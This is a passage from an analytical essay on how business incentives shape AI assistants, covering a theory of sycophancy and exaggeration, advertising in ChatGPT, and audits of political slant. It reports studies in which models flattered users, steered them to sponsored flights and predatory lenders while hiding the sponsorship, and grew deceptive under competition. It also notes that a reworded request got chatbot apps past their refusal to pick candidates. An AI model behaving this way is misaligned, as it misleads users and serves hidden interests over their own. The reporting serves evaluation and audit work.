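A model with poor evidence stays close to what the user already expects, while one with good evidence relies less on that expectation, so its answers vary more. To make a weak model look strong, the company therefore has to push the model's answers away from the user's expectation, which is the opposite of sycophancy.

If the user checks every answer with the same probability, the company always gains from exaggerating a little. The loss from being checked at all is the same whatever the company does, so it doesn't discourage exaggeration. The penalty for exaggerating depends on the square of the exaggeration, so it is negligible when the exaggeration is slight, but even a slight exaggeration makes the answers look more like the advertised model's.

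Cheng and Reshidi illustrate the result with β_L = 0.3 and β_H = 0.97. The table uses these values for Luis, who expects an elasticity of −0.5 when the model's honest estimate is −0.13.

| Share of answers the user checks | Distance from the user's expectation, compared with honesty | What the model would tell Luis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 times | +0.17 |
| A quarter | 1.19 times | −0.06 |
| All | 1.06 times | −0.11 |

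If nobody checked its answers, the model would tell a man who fears job losses that a higher minimum wage creates jobs. Cheng and Reshidi rightly stress that the model isn't honest even when everyone checks, but in this example it comes close, and few people would care about the difference between −0.11 and −0.13.

### Checking surprises and sycophancy

If the user checks surprising answers more often, the company can avoid scrutiny by keeping answers close to what she expects. The company still imitates the advertised model's spread of answers, but it now multiplies each answer's weight by e^(−D₀α). With the settings above, D₀ is about 9.6, so an answer that the user checks a quarter of the time (α = 0.25) keeps only about 9 percent of the weight it would have if she never checked it.

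A simpler calculation shows why a partial shift toward the user pays. When the advertised standard is nearly perfect, the company's problem reduces to minimising

chance of a check × (the model's remaining uncertainty + distortion²)

Suppose the honest estimate is 1 unit from what the user expects, and the model's remaining uncertainty, measured as a variance, is also 1. The user checks 10 percent of answers that match her expectation, and the share she checks rises by 10 percentage points for each unit of surprise.

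| Distance of the answer from her expectation | Chance of a check | Uncertainty + distortion² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 20% | 1.00 | 0.200 |
| 2/3 | 16.7% | 1.11 | 0.185 |
| 0 (complete agreement) | 10% | 2.00 | 0.200 |

The best policy for the company is to shift the assistant's answer a third of the way from the honest one toward the user's view. Agreeing with her completely is no better for the company than honesty, because when she does check, she finds the answer badly wrong.

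Cheng and Reshidi also compute a case without that simplification, keeping β_L at 0.3 and β_H at 0.97. The user never checks an answer she fully expects, and the chance that she checks rises steeply toward 25 percent as answers become more surprising. The model is then sycophantic about 85 percent of the time and exaggerates only when its evidence is far from what she expects. If she instead checked a quarter of all answers regardless of content, the model would always exaggerate.

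Frequent checking isn't enough to prevent sycophancy if the user still checks surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones. By one of their conditions, a model with these settings would sometimes be sycophantic even if the user checked 90 percent of the least surprising answers, as long as the rate rose steeply enough toward 100 percent for more surprising ones.

### Why the two theories disagree

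In both theories, a weak source gains by resembling a strong one, but the theories differ in how a strong source answers. When a question has two possible answers, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory, the strong source gives the expected answer more often than the weak one does (80 percent of the time against 74 percent in Luis's case). When the answer is a number, the strong source's answers are farther from the expected one than the weak source's are. A company whose users never checked its answers would therefore have a reason to agree with Luis about whether a rule exempts his café, and to exaggerate when he asked how large the rule's effect would be. An experiment could test this by asking assistants the same questions in both forms.

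Many real questions fall somewhere between. "Should the city raise the minimum wage?" sounds like a yes-or-no question, but a good answer includes magnitudes.

### Is it sensible to check only surprises?

In Cheng and Reshidi's setting, someone who just wants the best estimate should check surprising answers less than expected ones, because a surprising answer is more likely to come from a good model. Checking surprising answers more makes sense only if the stakes rise quickly enough as answers become more surprising. An accountant might be in that position if her clients blame her for mistakes only when she departs from last year's method.

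The evidence on when real users check answers is mixed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, participants mentioned both answers that seemed strange or illogical and how much an error would matter. High stakes prompted 38.9 percent of respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* to double-check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that checking depended mainly on the person, and that people who already trusted chatbots checked less.

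In the theory, a person's checking habits give the company a reason to flatter her only if she is more likely to check answers that seem wrong to her. They give it no such reason if she checks everything, checks nothing, or checks all of her tax questions and none of her cooking questions, because within each topic she is no more likely to check a surprising answer than any other. A habit of checking answers that seem too agreeable would work against the incentive to flatter, and some people have this habit. A participant in *Verification Without Distrust* became suspicious when a chatbot apologised and came round to his view "without proper logical reasoning".

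### Why the topic matters

The theory was partly designed to explain why sycophancy varies by subject. Sycophancy fades when a model is almost as good on a topic as advertised, because a check reveals little. It also fades when the model knows almost nothing about the topic. Such a model's honest estimates would nearly all repeat the user's expectation, which would reveal how little it knows, so the company makes the estimates vary more. Sycophancy is therefore most common in between, where a model is useful but well below its advertised standard.

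When users check surprising answers more, raising the advertised standard of accuracy makes sycophancy more common. If a company improves its model's mathematics but not its legal advice, and advertises the improvement, it has more reason to shade the legal advice toward what clients expect. If the advertised standard is high enough, the shading is more severe on topics where the model's remaining uncertainty is larger relative to how much its honest answers vary.

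Cheng and Reshidi cite two findings that fit their theory. Çelebi and colleagues found that models adopted a wrong answer from a self-described expert more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. Ranaldi and Pucci found more sycophancy on questions of opinion than on questions with an objective answer. But both findings would also fit a simpler explanation, that a model is less likely to defer to a mistaken user when it has high confidence in its own answer, as it might in arithmetic. Cheng and Reshidi don't test their theory against data.

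They also do not explain how the incentive would get into a real model. Nobody trains an assistant directly on whether users think it matches its advertising. But a company could create a similar incentive by accident if it chose between versions by how many users came back, as OpenAI partly did with the HH update of GPT-4o. If users mostly check answers that surprise them, and are less likely to return after catching an error, the version that surprises them less will look better. This would happen even if the company had removed every reward for agreement from its training. This route is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it has produced sycophancy in any product.

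### From newspapers to assistants

An assistant can tailor its answers to each user, whereas a newspaper sells everyone the same edition. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT tailored its answers to the political views it inferred from a user. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, sellers slant toward the beliefs their readers share. When answers are tailored, each user is a separate market, so the seller slants toward that user's beliefs.

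This weakens the protection that comes from reading widely. When Dana reads a left-wing paper and a right-wing one, she gets the facts that each leaves out. When she asks two assistants that tailor their answers to her, both may leave out the facts she wouldn't like. To find those facts, she would have to ask again as if she were Luis.

Newspapers also print their errors in public, where rivals and critics can point them out. If an assistant misleads Luis about the city's rule, usually only he sees the answer, and even if he discovers the mistake, other users learn nothing from it. Blatant flattery still becomes public, as it did in April 2025, because many people notice it at once and tell each other. When an assistant slightly favors one side in the studies it mentions, users have little evidence to compare. Public tests and audits could do some of the checking that individual users don't.

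Switching costs can weaken or strengthen a company's incentive to be accurate. A user may stay with a mediocre assistant because it remembers her projects or because she is used to it. If she would stay whatever happened, the company can be careless about accuracy. But suppose Luis would put up with small doubts and leave only after catching a definite error. The difference between 52 and 43 percent confidence in the earlier example then doesn't matter, because he would stay at either level. The agreeable answer fails a check more than twice as often as the honest one, so any chance that he checks favours honesty. Over many conversations, though, small doubts could add up until he left anyway.

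The case for reputation is strongest in coding and mathematics. A program that doesn't run exposes the mistake within seconds, so nearly every answer gets some kind of check, almost regardless of how surprising it is. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory, this much checking is well above the threshold for honesty, and in Cheng and Reshidi's it leaves only a slight exaggeration. The protection doesn't extend to questions such as whether a programmer's design is good, where a wrong answer may take months to disprove.

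Dana and Luis's question about the minimum wage is near the other extreme. If the city raises its minimum, neither will ever see what would have happened without the increase, and economists with payroll records still disagree about past cases. Part of the question concerns values and has no factual answer to check. A company can't profit from even-handedness on that part through a reputation for accuracy, although it might through a reputation for fairness.

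### Does competition cure bias?

Evidence from finance is mixed. Hong and Kacperczyk, in *Competition and Bias*, studied stock analysts, whose conflicts of interest make their earnings forecasts too optimistic. When two brokerage houses merge, they often dismiss one of two analysts who cover the same company, so that company loses a forecaster for reasons unrelated to its prospects. In the year after such mergers, forecasts for the affected companies became more optimistic, so competition had apparently been limiting the bias.

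Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of a third rating agency, Fitch, in a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated. As Fitch expanded, the two incumbents' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default.

The contrast may arise because companies report their earnings every few months, so investors soon learn which analysts were wrong, whereas defaults are rare and can take years. The borrowers who pay for most ratings also want high ones, and more competition gives them more agencies to try. These are only two industries, and Becker and Milbourn offer several possible explanations for their result. But if this one is right, competition among assistants should improve answers about code and do less for answers about politics or personal quarrels, where the person choosing the assistant may also want a particular verdict.

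In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated audiences by winning customers, votes or social media engagement. A 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with 22.3 percent more disinformation. On social media, 7.5 percent more engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. But the models were playing sellers, candidates and influencers, whose job is to persuade. An assistant's users come back with new questions, so they have more chances than those audiences to discover that it misled them.

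So far, assistants don't seem to be following that path. Conlon and Schwardmann found little evidence that market forces or users' choices are making sycophancy more harmful to decisions.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a more precise condition for when several flawed assistants help. A user can do as well with them as with one perfectly aligned assistant if some weighted mixture of the companies' objectives comes close to her own. This could happen, for example, if every company tries to give users what they want but errs in a different direction. The user also has to consult several assistants, like the reader who buys both newspapers.

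Slant from owners' politics could meet that condition, because owners disagree with one another. Sycophancy is less likely to, because sycophantic assistants all err toward the user's view. All the models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured the user's leaning, so adding more assistants would not by itself offset the bias.

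## Do advertising and subscriptions reward different behaviour?

A company's need to keep a reputation for accuracy protects users mainly on questions where they can check the answers. On other questions, their protection depends more on how the company earns its money.

### What 500 more messages are worth

Suppose Luis pays $20 a month for an assistant, and each message costs the company 1 cent to answer. If he sends 1,000 messages a month, the company keeps $10. If he sends 1,500, it keeps $5. Dana uses a free version, where ads bring in an average of 1.5 cents a message. The company makes $5 from her first 1,000 messages and another $2.50 from the next 500. It therefore has an incentive to prolong Dana's conversations and keep Luis's short.

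| Who pays | Effect of 500 extra messages on profit | Whom the company has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| The user, by flat subscription | −$5.00 | A user deciding whether to cancel |
| Advertisers, at 1.5 cents a message | +$2.50 | Advertisers, and users who can leave for nothing |
| The user or a developer, at 1.5 cents a message | +$2.50 | Someone who sees the bill grow |
| An employer, by flat fee per employee | −$5.00 | A manager who may rarely use the assistant |
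| An owner who covers the losses | −$5.00 | The owner |

The table makes subscriptions look safer than they are, because it leaves out cancellations. If 10 percent of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months, so at $10 a month Luis would bring in $100. If flattery led him to send 1,500 messages a month and also to keep his subscription longer, he would have to stay more than twice as long before the flattery raised the company's profit.

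But agreeing with Luis needn't take more messages than correcting him. If flattery left his use at 1,000 messages and cut the cancellation rate to 8 percent, he would stay 12.5 months on average and be worth $125. A flat fee gives the company a reason to keep conversations short, but it doesn't penalise flattery. Nobody outside the companies knows how much flattery reduces cancellations.

When customers pay per use, the company earns more the more they use the assistant, as it does with advertising, but padding an answer also costs the customer money. With business contracts, the incentives depend largely on what the business wants. An employer that buys an assistant for its accountants would probably want it to catch their mistakes, while a travel site that builds the same model into its booking page may want it to sell the tickets that earn the highest commission.

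An owner who covers a company's losses can risk annoying both users and advertisers, and may care more about influence than profit. Outside investors usually expect a profit eventually, so they reward whatever promises growth. OpenAI still depends on such investors. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company "remains far off from profitability".

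### How ads came to ChatGPT

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising in a chatbot "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", but on 16 January 2026 the company announced that it would try it. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) justified ads as a way to pay for free and cheap access. Under its principles, ads would not influence answers and would be separate and clearly labelled, advertisers would not see conversations, and users would always have a way to use ChatGPT without ads. The company also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

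OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February. It showed them to logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month, and kept the more expensive plans free of ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company chose ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats, and the user's earlier reactions to ads. Users could turn off this personalisation, and those on the Free plan could refuse ads altogether if they accepted fewer free messages a day. OpenAI excluded users it knew or predicted to be under 18, and it kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics.

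The ads appear below the answer. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, October 2026), a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns, and the system then runs an auction. OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, calls this a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click.

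In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose Luis asks how to cut costs in his café. A coffee-machine seller bids $4 with a relevance of 0.6, for a total score of 2.4. A payroll company bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, for a total score of 2.0. The coffee-machine seller wins despite its lower bid, and pays $3.33 (2.0 / 0.6) if Luis clicks.

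The business grew quickly:

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| March | OpenAI announces expansion to Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| May | Businesses can buy ads themselves and pay per click |
| August | Ads reach an annual pace of $1 billion, in more than 40 countries |
| October | Ads are available in 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers have used them |
| Early December | The annual pace is $3 billion after Cyber Monday |

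The May changes come from OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), the August figures from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and the October ones from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The last figure is the least reliable guide to the future. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the annual pace had been $2 billion before the holiday season, and EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that the jump may not last.

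Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. Even $3 billion a year is only about 7.5 percent of the company's annual income at its third-quarter pace. But the pressure to increase advertising income may be growing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes a report that OpenAI, which is preparing to go public, wants employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of attracting more users. Fourteen months earlier, the company's internal goal had been more daily users.

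### What rivals do

Anthropic has refused ads, including ones kept separate from the answers. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that any advertising would create an incentive to maximise how long people use Claude and how often they return, although "the most useful AI interaction might be a short one". It adds that advertising incentives tend to expand once a product has them.

Anthropic's refusal to put ads in Claude is also marketing. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company publicised it with a Super Bowl commercial aimed at competitors that put ads in their chatbots. That gives Anthropic something to lose if it changes its mind, though eMarketer's *Anthropic bets on trust over ads in AI chat* notes that it left that possibility open. Anthropic's argument against ads also doesn't address subscribers who keep paying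 because Claude agrees with them.

Google put ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google had extended the ads to eleven more countries by December. Since December, Meta has used conversations with its assistant in most countries to help choose the ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta can therefore profit from a conversation without showing an ad in it, and it learns more when people say more about themselves.

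Elon Musk, who controls xAI, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from its chatbot, Grok. If xAI sold placement inside Grok's answers, it would be doing something OpenAI has promised not to do.

OpenAI's case for ads also has some merit. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and many couldn't or wouldn't pay $20 a month. If ads pay for a better model on the free plan, those users may get more accurate answers. Whether they are better off overall depends on how much advertising distorts the answers, which it could do in at least three ways.

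### Paying for a recommendation

The most obvious danger is that the assistant recommends whatever earns the company money. In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would do this. They gave a flight-booking assistant hidden instructions that named certain airlines as sponsors and suggested favouring them. When a user asked for a flight, the assistant had to choose between a cheap one and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

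Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended it to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor. In another test, when the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, every model at least sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative.

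The models rarely lied about the flights, but they often omitted information. In a later test, Claude 4.5 Opus, which had been among the least likely to push the sponsored flight, failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98 percent of relevant cases, and GPT-5.1 failed to do so in 89 percent. GPT-5.1 also recommended sponsored predatory lenders to users with money trouble 71 percent of the time.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten freely downloadable models and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 17 to 81 percent. Both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 100 trials.

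When the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the options, the downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight only 1 percent of the time, and the OpenAI models never did. The table probably helps because it puts the two prices side by side. But the experimenters had given the models both flights. A real assistant could leave the cheaper flight out of the table, and a user who doesn't suspect anything has no reason to ask for a table.

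These experiments show how models behave when their instructions mention sponsors. OpenAI says it doesn't let advertising influence ChatGPT's answers, so the results are not evidence that ChatGPT favours its advertisers. They apply more directly to the travel site, which can already write such instructions. They also suggest that a company could break a promise like OpenAI's without retraining its model, and that the model couldn't be relied on to refuse.

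### Do users notice?

Advertising and subscriptions mostly don't reward different behaviour. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 22.3 percent of people whose chatbot openly pushed sponsored books said they noticed any bias. Those who did notice were good at naming the promoted books, so the hard part was becoming suspicious at all.

That is easier to understand given how the chatbots did it. They praised the sponsored books lavishly, but the best predictors of success were the ways they treated the others. They attached warnings and caveats to the books without sponsors, or described them so flatly that nobody would want them. Someone looking for a sales pitch would see nothing wrong with a dull sentence about a different book. (The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so they can't be sure which ones caused people to choose a sponsored title.)

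People who had received the chatbot's sales pitch were about as likely to turn down a dollar and keep their book as people who had received no pitch, so they weren't simply going along with the chatbot either. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points when the researchers revealed the sponsorship.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people judge ads in AI answers, cites earlier work that also found that users often failed to recognise personalised ads inside a chatbot's responses, and sometimes preferred responses that didn't disclose them. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether answers are independent of advertising. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". One would expect that result if the answers were independent, but also if they weren't and users hadn't noticed.

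The e-book experiment offers some support for OpenAI's design, because ads outside the answer seem to influence people much less than a chatbot promoting the product. When the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8 percent of people chose a sponsored one. That was only about 4 percentage points more than with an ordinary search page, and the difference could be due to chance.

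It is unclear how long ads will stay outside ChatGPT's answers. In January, OpenAI suggested that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions directly before buying, and in August it said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, expresses doubt that advertisers will be content with a labelled box, because ChatGPT's great strength is personal conversation. A user who chats with an ad knows it is an ad, but "Sponsored" labels did little to protect people in the e-book experiment.

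### Keeping people talking

Advertising might also change answers that have nothing to do with products. In the example at the start of this section, Dana's extra messages earned the company money whatever they were about, so it gained by making every conversation longer. An assistant might prolong a conversation by ending each answer with a question, or by agreeing with Dana so that she enjoyed staying.

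Payment per click weakens this incentive. By August, most ad campaigns in ChatGPT paid for clicks or for results such as purchases. At $3 a click, an average of 1.5 cents a message means one click for every 200 messages, but some conversations will produce more clicks than others. If Dana spends 500 messages complaining about her manager, she costs the company $5 and may never see anything she wants to buy. Ten messages about a new laptop could be worth more to the company than all 500 of hers. Long personal conversations still have some value, because OpenAI can use past chats to choose which ads to show later.

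The incentive also disappears if a message earns less than it costs. Before the holidays, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in $2 billion a year from an audience of about 1.2 billion weekly users, or around 14 cents per user per month. The figure for free users is higher, because that audience includes subscribers who see no ads. But if each message really cost 1 cent, 14 cents would pay for only 14 messages. At those rates, OpenAI would lose money on a typical heavy user and would want to ration free messages, sell more ads, or persuade people to subscribe. As ads earn more or models get cheaper to run, longer conversations become more attractive.

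OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent is therefore useful, but it doesn't mention how often people come back, which Anthropic named as the other measure that advertising would encourage. OpenAI was already giving weight to return visits when it released its flattering update to GPT-4o, nine months before it announced any ads. Because a company can face this pressure without advertisers, a ban on ads wouldn't remove it.

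### Avoiding subjects that advertisers dislike

Many advertisers don't want their brand next to a conversation about war, suicide or abortion. OpenAI's exclusions prevent most such placements, and some advertisers can also list "Negative Phrases" to keep their ads away from particular subjects.

This helps Dana and Luis because a restaurant chain shouldn't be able to buy the space under an answer about raising the minimum wage, which is a political topic. But that answer then earns no advertising money, while a conversation about café furniture might. The company would gain if its assistant dealt with the political question in two bland sentences and then offered to help with something else. That would resemble the false balance described earlier, and it could look like caution.

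There is no good evidence that this has happened in ChatGPT. The effect would also be hard to distinguish from other causes of bland answers, since a company may avoid political detail to prevent complaints from users or governments. If an assistant answered the same political questions more fully for subscribers than for people who see ads, that would be clearer evidence.

### Can outsiders test the promise?

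The NYU Stern Center, citing the writer Alberto Romero, argues that users cannot tell whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted the answers, because they cannot see its training data or how it fine-tunes its models. That is true of an individual user, but researchers can do better by comparing many answers.

Researchers could, for example, record how often ChatGPT recommends each of several hundred brands before and after some of them start advertising. If ChatGPT recommended the advertisers more often afterwards but not the others, that would cast doubt on the promise. OpenAI's expansion into 26 countries at once in October 2026 also allowed researchers to compare answers there with answers in countries where nothing had changed.

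A crude bias would show up quickly, but a small one would take more work to detect. To detect a rise from 20 to 22 percent in how often ChatGPT recommends a brand, researchers would need roughly 6,500 answers from each period (for an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual significance level). They would also have to rule out other explanations, because a brand that buys ads may improve its website or get more press at the same time, and OpenAI may update the model during the study.

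Testing a model through OpenAI's developer API can miss ads, because a company can add sponsored content after the model has answered. *LLMAdBench* describes PILA, a system by Zhang and colleagues that rewrites a finished answer to include an ad without changing the model that wrote it. Ordinary tests of ability wouldn't reveal much either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling a model to insert ads lowered its scores on some benchmarks by only about 2 percent.

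Software that detects ads could help. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) describes a dataset for developing such detectors. It contains 11,303 answers from two AI search services, Microsoft Copilot and YouChat. GPT-4 inserted ads into 6,401 of them. But a detector trained to recognise promotional passages may miss the tactic that mattered most in the e-book experiment, playing down the merits of the alternatives.

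Tests of this behaviour can also give wrong results. When Maier and colleagues first repeated the flight experiment from its published description, models appeared to recommend the sponsored flight 4.7 percent of the time, compared with the 65 percent or so expected from the original results. The language model used as a judge had run out of space before giving its verdicts, so their program recorded every case as unclear. Another error made models appear to hide sponsorship only 3 percent of the time, compared with about 96 percent in the original. A company could cite a faulty test like that as proof of its independence, so outside testers need to publish their code and raw answers.

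Outsiders would find it hardest to test how OpenAI chooses between versions of its model. Suppose two versions are equally accurate, but one more often ends its answers by suggesting something to buy. Its users will probably click on more ads. If staff under orders to raise revenue see the click numbers when they decide which version to release, they may pick that version, even though the model was never given an advertiser's name and no advertiser paid for a particular answer. Outsiders could notice that the new version mentions shopping more, but to learn why OpenAI chose it, they would need the company's test results and its recorded reasons for the decision.

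## How even-handed are companies' assistants, and does public pressure help?

Political slant is easier to test for than hidden favours to advertisers, because anyone can ask an assistant to argue both sides of a question and compare the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have published tests on which their own models do well. Most tests by outsiders have found that assistants lean left, at least by American standards. Much of the disagreement arises because the tests use different tasks.

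### The companies' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might consist of a request for a persuasive essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and a request for one against it. Other requests are for stories, jokes or an assessment of the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers on three points. For even-handedness, it compares their depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. It also checks whether each answer acknowledges the other side, and whether the model refused to help.

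Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent on even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89, and Meta's Llama 4 66. Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. GPT-5's score may not describe ChatGPT well, because Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without standing instructions but gave the other models theirs. It found that such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

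The even-handedness score can't detect sycophancy. An assistant that wrote a glowing, one-sided essay for Dana and an equally glowing one for Luis would get full marks, even if both came away more certain. The score for acknowledging the other side partly makes up for this. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side most often, in 46 percent of its answers, compared with 31 percent for Llama 4. A low score isn't always a fault, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want caveats in it. None of the three scores measures whether the answers are true.

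OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an angry liberal question through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. A version of GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
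- covering one side of a question that has several legitimate ones
- refusing to engage without a good reason

OpenAI's test measures whether a model amplifies the user's viewpoint, which is political sycophancy. Anthropic's main score does not measure this. In OpenAI's test, angry questions produced the most bias, and angry liberal questions produced more than angry conservative ones.

OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors. But the older models' scores were only 0.107 and 0.138, so the improvement is about three or four hundredths of a point. It is hard to know whether users would notice, because the scale has no natural unit, and even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero.

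The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 200 were political, 0.01 percent of all answers would be 2 percent of the political ones.

### What outsiders found

Researchers used to give models political quizzes that place a person on a left-right scale. But people rarely use assistants that way, and a model that declines the quiz gets no score. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that safeguards against such questions were easy to get around in most chatbots, but not in Gemini or Claude Sonnet 4.

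As Harrison (2025) recounts in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers. On 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans thought all eight companies' models leaned left, and Democrats thought seven companies' models did. People perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. They couldn't reliably distinguish Google's or DeepSeek's models from neutral.

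One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and people judged it left-leaning.

In mid-2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and classified their arguments as left or right. The table shows the Post's results, as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, alongside Anthropic's results.

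| Company | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test (2025) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments in the Post's audit (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 94–95% (two Claude models) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4) | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | 70% (V4 Pro) |
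| Gab | Not tested | 50% (Arya) |

The four companies that appear in both columns come in the same order. This suggests that the tests' results differ more in how much slant they show than in which companies have it. But the match could be luck, since there are only four companies and two are nearly tied.

### Why the results differ

An assistant could write equally good essays for Dana and Luis and still tell their neighbour, who only asks what the city should do, that it should raise the wage. Anthropic's test mostly measures how assistants handle requests like Dana's and Luis's, while the Post's audit measures how they answer questions like the neighbour's. Claude could therefore score 94 percent on Anthropic's test and give one-sided answers 43 percent of the time in the Post's audit without either test being wrong.

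The Post's method has a weakness because, as The Decoder points out, some right-leaning positions in the audit conflict with scientific consensus. A truthful assistant should sometimes give a one-sided answer on those. But that doesn't justify all of the slant, because GPT-5.5 also took sides on the death penalty and higher taxes for the wealthy, which are largely questions of value.

Surveys of the public have a similar problem. Hall told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct, and that neutrality is "not a panacea". He and his colleagues chose questions on which people disagree mostly about values, so their results provide little evidence of how the public would judge an accurate answer to a factual question.

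How partisan an assistant looks also depends on the country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes 148,000 texts that six models wrote about 107 issues in Swedish politics. The researchers compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's parties before its 2026 election. Only Grok stood out, while the others usually ended up near the middle and GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Some of the contrast with the Post's audit must come from the tasks, since the Chalmers tasks were closer to Anthropic's. But an assistant that looks left-wing in the United States may also look moderate in Sweden, and a company can sell only a limited number of versions.

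### Search and memory

Most tests question a model through the interface for developers. Consumers use a finished product that may search the web and remember earlier conversations, either of which can change the answer.

In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in 479 American races. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), the request ended, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." With web search on, Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent.

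Those percentages leave out refusals and picks from outside the two main parties. When these are included, the counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) show that Grok picked the Republican in 66 percent of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 75 percent. The gap is still large, although both companies say their products are fair.

The consumer apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The objection is reasonable, but other companies build their products on the version that Convovo tested. Parikh also got the apps to recommend candidates by rewording the request, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*.

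Grok's choices seem to depend heavily on the web pages it finds. Its searches turned up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. When the researchers turned off search and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. They had changed two things at once, but in a smaller test reported in Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), Grok without web access also refused in 27 of 30 cases.

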